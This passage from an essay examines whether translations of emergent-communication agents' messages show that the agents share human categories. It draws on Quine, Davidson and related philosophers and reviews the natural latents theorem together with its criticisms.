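| seeded iterated learning | more regular than before | about as good as before, except for rare words | not tested |
| several tasks | not at risk, because the orders were fixed | somewhat better preserved | not tested |
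| noisy-channel reranker | nearly unchanged | nearly unchanged | no sign of them |

The last column is the hardest to fill in because it requires comparing agents with people, which only Lazaridou and colleagues did. Private meanings can develop even when every sentence is a human caption, so the reranker's good result is probably due as much to its model of the listener as to the frozen captioning model.

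### More than one stable language

Lu and colleagues also stopped seeded iterated learning after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with task reward alone. Each time, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising. The method had therefore been keeping the agents close to English throughout training, rather than helping them past a difficult early stage.

Words evidently didn't need their ordinary meanings to work under these rewards. This doesn't show that the agents preferred other categories, since they may only have renamed the ordinary ones. A receiver that builds spearmen on hearing "swordman" can still distinguish the two units, and a corrected dictionary would make its language readable. But if "Mike has a hat" has come to mean a picture with darker pixels, the sender may be using a distinction that no single English word expresses. BLEU penalises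 both renamed and new categories, so a falling score doesn't show which has occurred.

Even when training on human captions throughout the game keeps an agent's English readable, the agent learns human categories along with the words. We therefore can't tell from its English which categories it would have developed without the captions.

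## What translation can show about the agents' categories

Evidence about the agents' own categories has to come from protocols that began without English. Even then, the experiments seldom establish the premises needed to conclude from a successful translation that the agents arrived at human categories, or from a failed translation that they arrived at different ones.

### The argument from success

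1. Translations of the agents' messages give a listener roughly the right beliefs, even in cases that played no part in making the translation.
2. They could not do this unless the agents' categories were close to those that human words draw.
3. People did not supply those categories.
4. So the agents found them independently.

Translations work at least roughly in new cases. In the study by Andreas and colleagues, a simulated listener given the phrases chosen by belief matching picked the right one of two birds 75 per cent of the time. But new photographs from the same source contain the same coincidences as the old ones, such as dolphins appearing with water, so testing the agents' categories requires pictures in which such properties occur separately.

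Agents' success with new material does not show that their symbols match human categories. Dessì and colleagues tested their agents on 80 categories absent from training, such as eucalyptus and drawer. Agents with separate vision networks, trained on altered copies of pictures, found the target in 72 per cent of these games, down from 81.5 per cent with familiar categories. Agents with a shared network, trained on identical pictures, fell only from 92.8 to 92.7 per cent. Yet only the symbols of the agents with separate networks had a significant link to human categories.

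The step from matching beliefs to matching categories is sound if the match is exact. Suppose that the sender ignores the distractor, that either of two objects x₁ and x₂ is equally likely to be the target, and that a phrase h always gives the same belief as the message m. By Bayes' rule,

p(m | x₁) / p(m | x₂) = p(h | x₁) / p(h | x₂)

for every pair of objects that the game compares and the message leaves in play. If the game compares every object with every other, people must use the phrase at rates proportional to the agent's rates for the message. A phrase that people use for half of all birds, and for nothing else, would then match a message that the agent sends for birds at some constant rate, and for nothing else.

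Real translations fall well short of this. Andreas and Klein found complete agreement across scenes for about a third of their message pairs. When two messages match only approximately, their categories may differ in rare cases or in cases that never occur in the game.

### Why the length of a translation matters

A long enough phrase can describe any category. Ohmer and colleagues built 64 objects from four colours, four sizes and four shapes. If we divide these objects at random into two groups of 32, English can describe either group exactly by listing all 32 objects, as in "small red cube or large blue sphere or ...". So if any translation counts, we learn nothing about the agents from a successful one.

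Short translations are much rarer. There are about 9 × 10¹⁷ ways to divide 64 objects into two equal groups, but only about 3.4 million phrases of up to five words from a vocabulary of 20. Even if every phrase described a different division, fewer than four divisions in a trillion would have an exact description that short. So if a sender's symbol means "large or red", the sender almost certainly didn't divide the objects at random.

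The translator has to fix the vocabulary in advance, because otherwise one invented word could stand for any group. The phrase must also give the listener more information than "thing" would.

Brevity can't establish why the sender doesn't use the other divisions. A network that receives colour and size as separate signals will sort more easily by either than by an arbitrary list, whether or not anything in the world makes such sorting better.

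### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Even a short translation that fits every observation may have equally good alternatives. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist notes "rabbit". The linguist can rule out "animal" and "white" by pointing at other things and asking "gavagai?". But this can't rule out "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also its parts and its present stage.

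The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but asking this requires a translation of "same". Someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate the speakers' word as "belongs to the same animal as", and everything the speakers say will still fit. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, so more evidence would not settle the question.

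This weakens the argument from success less than one might expect. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" pick out the same photographs, so if a category is just the set of things for which a sender uses the same message, the category is the same under either translation. Belief matching would give both phrases a divergence of zero. The translation leaves open how the sender represents the members of its category, for instance whether as lasting objects or as patterns of ears and fur. Anyone who infers that the agents have the human concept of a rabbit, and not just that they group rabbits together, is making a further claim about how the agents represent rabbits.

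The uncertainty about dolphins and water is more ordinary, because a picture of a dolphin on a white background can help settle it, whereas no picture can distinguish rabbits from their undetached parts.

Longer messages may narrow the choice of translation. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that the way words combine is evidence about what they mean. Suppose speakers of a language with a word for "white" reject "white gavagai" for a brown rabbit with a white tail. This counts against translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part", since the tail is a white rabbit part. A defender of that translation could take the word for "white" to mean "part of a white animal", but that meaning would also have to fit when speakers apply the word to paper. Single-symbol messages provide no such evidence.

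### Human categories by other routes

In most of these experiments, the weakest premise is that people did not supply the categories. Dessì and colleagues point out that the earlier games with photographs relied, in effect, on the many human labels used to pretrain the image networks. Ohmer and colleagues' experiment with changed training labels is direct evidence that labels can shape messages.

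English categories can also reach the agents through the photographs. ImageNet is organised around the nouns of WordNet, so each picture is included as an example of something English has a noun for. Such a collection is likely to contain clusters that match English nouns, and a learner can find some of them without communicating, as Dessì and colleagues' comparison with SimCLR showed.

People can also supply categories through the choice of distractors, for instance by always pairing two different concepts, as Bouchacourt and Baroni did. The four-object game shows how strongly such a rule can steer the agents. Suppose that the distractor always differs from the target in colour:

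| Sender sorts by | Random distractor | Distractor of the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| colour | 5/6 | 1 |
| shape | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| red circle or blue square, against the rest | 5/6 | 3/4 |

The reward now favours colour, although nobody has labelled anything "red" for the agents. Distractors from other human categories would favour those categories in the same way.

Dessì and colleagues went furthest in removing these influences. They used unlabelled pictures, random distractors and no pretrained vision, and they allowed more than twice as many symbols as there were ImageNet categories so that the vocabulary size would not indicate the number of categories. The remaining human choices were the photographs and the decision that cropping, recolouring and blurring do not change what a picture shows. Under these conditions the symbols matched ImageNet's labels only modestly better than chance,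 so there is rather little successful translation to explain in the one experiment that comes close to satisfying the premise.

A cleaner experiment would use pictures taken by cameras at random times and places, so that nobody chose the subjects. If short English phrases still fitted the symbols, independent discovery would be a much better explanation than it is now. The network's design would still be a human contribution, though possibly a small one. Bouchacourt and Baroni found that their agents' representations correlated somewhat with the input even before training, which they attribute to untrained networks' ability to extract useful features from images.

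### The argument from failure

1. Nobody found a good translation of the agents' messages.
2. An adequate translator would have found one if the agents had used human categories.
3. The game gave the agents reason to use human categories.
4. So the agents' categories differ from human ones.

Researchers can test whether a translator is adequate, and one published system does badly. Levy and colleagues' method translated the zebras in a Chinese caption as elephants, but this error is no reason to think that Chinese speakers group animals in an unfamiliar way.

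A failed translation is weaker evidence of different categories if the translator often fails even when the categories match. Suppose that a translator succeeds with 60 per cent of protocols that use human categories and 5 per cent of those that don't, and that we initially consider the two kinds equally likely. A success raises the probability of human categories to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92 per cent. A failure raises the probability of different categories only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or 70 per cent. These numbers are invented, but success will also be stronger evidence than failure for any translator that rarely succeeds by accident and often fails for lack of data.

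To estimate the real rates, researchers could test the translator on descriptions that people wrote for the same game. They would replace each word with an arbitrary symbol and cut the messages to match the agents' in length and number. If the translator could not recover the original descriptions, its results on the agents' messages would not be evidence about whether the agents' categories are human.

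The premise that the game gave the agents reason to use human categories is also often false. People use the word "dog" to warn, to buy food and to tell stories, whereas a sender in a referential game only has to distinguish one picture from a few others. If the brightness of a patch is enough to do that, the sender may never mention dogs, even if its vision network distinguishes them. An agent's messages can leave out categories it has, so an agent with human categories can still produce untranslatable messages.

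Messages that compare the target with the distractor are a special case. If a symbol means "the more animal-like of the two", English has no noun for it but can easily express it with a phrase, as it does with "the bigger one". A translator that looks for a fixed set of objects behind each symbol will fail on these messages, but the failure is not evidence of an unfamiliar category. Bouchacourt and Baroni compare their agents to people in conversation, who form temporary agreements on what to call something, which psychologists call conceptual pacts. For example, two friends might call a certain abstract drawing "the ice skater", and a translator with only a dictionary would not know what they meant.

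Some messages combine several familiar concepts, like Toquebiau and colleagues' symbol for smiling, young and blond faces. Searching for such combinations quickly becomes difficult as the number of attributes in them grows. With 40 labelled attributes, there are 80 ways to state that a face has or lacks one of them, and 79,040 ways to do so for three. A translator that tries only single attributes will miss the combination, and one that tries every triple will find many that fit by chance unless it has a lot of data.

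The conclusion that the agents' categories "differ" is also ambiguous. A category can have no English name and still be easy for people to understand, such as "smiling, young and blond". It would be far more surprising if the agents had a category that people could not grasp however long the explanation, and a translator's failure is almost no evidence that they do.

### Could a language be wholly untranslatable?

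The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that it makes no sense to suppose, as many people do, that speakers of different languages might organise the world in ways that have nothing in common. He took such a difference to mean that neither language could be translated into the other, and asked what could show that an activity was speech if nobody could translate any of it.

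Davidson held that treating sounds as speech means crediting the speaker with beliefs and intentions, and that we can't attribute beliefs in any detail without interpreting what the speaker says. Evidence that nobody could interpret an activity in our language would therefore also be evidence that it was not speech. The alien scheme is also supposed to be largely true as well as untranslatable. But our best account of truth, the logician Alfred Tarski's, explains what it means for a sentence to be true by translating it, as in "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Davidson thought that without translation, we don't know what it means to call the scheme true.

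Davidson used a different example for partial failure of translation. A ketch sails by, and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. Both boats have two masts, and the position of the rear mast distinguishes them. Perhaps your companion has misjudged where the mast is, or perhaps he uses "yawl" for ketches too. We interpret people by assuming that most of what they believe is true, and this leaves no sharp line between a difference in belief and a difference in concepts.

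Some critics think Davidson's conclusion makes reality depend on what we can understand. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), imagines people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and a philosopher among them who argued like Davidson would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to understand. We might be in the same position with respect to other minds. The example is less extreme than the case Davidson rejected, since these people could still translate much of what other adults say.

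Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, raised an objection in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) by distinguishing translating a language from learning it. Quine's linguist might learn to recognise gavagais as the speakers do and still find no English word or phrase for them. If so, people can understand a language that they can't translate. Karten and colleagues' participants did something similar on a small scale when they learned to send symbols for patches of a grid that have no names.

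Unlike with Davidson's speakers, researchers can recognise the agents' signals without translating any of them, by checking whether the receiver does worse with random messages. Davidson could reply that this test shows only that the messages are signals, not that they form a language, since agents could pass it without having beliefs or intentions. The reply seems fair, but it means his argument leaves open whether a protocol could be entirely untranslatable.

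Trained agents do, however, produce cases much like his yawl example. A sender that has learned English names and uses "dolphin" for a stretch of sea may be mistaking the sea for a dolphin, or it may use the word for both. Researchers can find out exactly what triggers the word by changing one part of a picture at a time. They may still have no way to decide whether the sender is making a mistake or using the word with a wider meaning, but the same pictures get the word under either description.

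### When translation is guaranteed

Davidson asked what could count as evidence for a language that nobody can translate. The theory of natural latents is instead an attempt to find conditions under which translation must be possible. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that a person's and a network's internal concepts could in principle be totally different, with no faithful mapping between them, but presents this as unlikely. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem that identifies cases in which this possibility can be ruled out.

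Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, with Alice using an internal variable A and Bob using B. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given A, so that P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A), and likewise given B. Redundancy means that A can be computed from either part alone, so that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. If the agents' predictions agree and mediation and redundancy both hold, A is a function of B, so anyone who knew B could in principle compute A.

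For any fixed value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But by redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so A has a single value for each value of B.

Conversely, Alice needs redundancy if she wants a guarantee that covers every Bob. Bob's variable could be a copy of X₁, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. For the same reason, it could be a copy of X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires.

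The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches. Predicting one batch's majority from the other batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful version of the proof halves this bound.

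The guarantee has two limits as evidence about categories. First, it works in only one direction, so Bob's variable may contain a great deal that Alice's does not. However, if both variables satisfy redundancy, each is a function of the other, and a dictionary between them exists. Second, "a function of" can be a very weak relation. If Bob stores half of a photograph pixel by pixel, his variable satisfies mediation, and Alice's concept can be computed from his pixels. But he has no category that corresponds to hers, and may never carry out the computation.

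### What the theorem says about the games

Referential games do not meet the agreement condition. The agents learn to send messages and choose pictures, but they are never trained to predict one part of a picture from another, so they have no stated probabilities that could agree with a person's.

Even if we supply the probabilities ourselves, the theory of natural latents does not pick out a category such as "dog" when sender and receiver get the same photograph. Let X₁ be the sender's copy and X₂ the receiver's. The only variable that accounts for all the dependence between these identical pictures is the complete picture, including its noise.

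In the version with different photographs, the program chooses a concept and picks one photograph of it for each agent. Given the concept, the two photographs are practically independent, and either one is usually enough to recognise the concept. "Dog" is therefore very nearly a natural latent over the two photographs, but this is because people labelled the photographs and the program used those labels to pick them. If the program picked pairs from the group "red circles and blue squares", that group would be a natural latent too.

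The agents' symbols don't satisfy the other two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation fails because, with 463 concepts and at most 100 symbols, a symbol usually leaves several concepts possible, so each photograph still carries information about the other. Redundancy also fails, since the symbol depends on the distractor in many of these games and someone who saw only the target could not work out which symbol the sender used.

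Most human words would not pass either, at least for the two halves of a single photograph. Once you know that a picture shows a bus, you can still use the left half to predict the colour of the right. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post about the theorem noted another gap, that people often care about things that can't be determined, even approximately, from typical sensors. The theorem doesn't predict that the agents' messages will be translatable, so it gives no reason for surprise if they are not.

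### Criticism of the hypothesis

Natural latents are meant to support the natural abstraction hypothesis, but some objections to this are mathematical. The agents must agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and the natural latent can depend entirely on the division. If X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of a picture of one of the four coloured shapes, the natural latent distinguishes all four shapes. If X₁ is the colour and X₂ the outline, the two are independent and the natural latent is empty. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind parts that are separate in space or time, which would favour the halves, but the theorem does not require this.

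A more serious difficulty is that the agents' predictions have to agree almost perfectly, and a low KL divergence between them is not enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel with a million bits of input and a million bits of output. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is small for a system of this size, yet Alice's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty.

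Readers disagreed about how much this matters. One replied that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds, and that people and networks with broadly similar experience probably don't differ like this. Others doubted that concepts ought to survive every small change in evidence, since one short scientific paper can overturn a theory. The post describes a partial fix, a standard way to construct a latent for each agent. The constructed latents stay close when the agents' predictions are close, but the bound on their difference gets worse as the number of variables grows.

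The gap matters because people and machines will never agree exactly. In the discussion of the 2025 theorem, a reader observed that a version allowing approximate agreement would be very powerful, because even an AI system far more capable than people would then need concepts that mapped onto theirs wherever its predictions were not much better. Wentworth and Lorell replied that their theorems do not always hold when agreement is only approximate, though a version based on Solomonoff's theory of induction does. They had also announced a proof that a looser kind of natural latent, which is easier to find in practice, always comes with one of the strict kind, but they withdrew it after finding a fatal flaw, and the problem is still open.

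Other critics accept the mathematics but doubt that it explains which concepts learners acquire. Adragna points out that any collection of dogs contains a huge number of natural latents. The dogs in any subset share whatever makes them dogs, plus anything else they have in common, such as grey fur and three legs. A set of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets. Even if a theorem showed that every such concept is translatable, it would not show which ones a sender will have symbols for.

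Wentworth and Lorell's partial answer relies on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for all the dependence between two parts of the world, so a system that has to predict one part from the other through a narrow channel will tend to represent it. This is plausible for systems that learn by prediction, but a sender in a referential game isn't given that prediction task, even though it does communicate through a narrow channel.

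One reader objected that Wentworth and Lorell's earlier account is circular, because it assumes that dogs are things and then works backwards to a definition that fits them. The reader contrasted this with thermodynamics, which began with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at entropy. Translation experiments run a similar risk when researchers score a protocol against a list of human categories, because any category not on the list counts as noise.

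The empirical case for the hypothesis is also open to dispute. Wentworth and Lorell argue that because small children can learn a word from a few examples, they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. They also cite the apparent human concepts inside neural networks and the success of combining parts of separately trained networks. Children's word learning is good evidence that people share categories, but people also have similar brains, so it provides little evidence about other learners.

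*An Ontology of Representations* questions the evidence from networks because researchers naturally notice and report features that look similar from one network to the next, such as detectors for edges and curves. A feature that resembles nothing familiar is harder to describe, and so less likely to appear in a paper. Published translations of agents' messages are selected in the same way, because a symbol for bears makes a better illustration than one that nobody could interpret. To avoid this bias, researchers could draw a random sample of symbols or features before looking at any, and report how many they could describe well enough to predict new cases.
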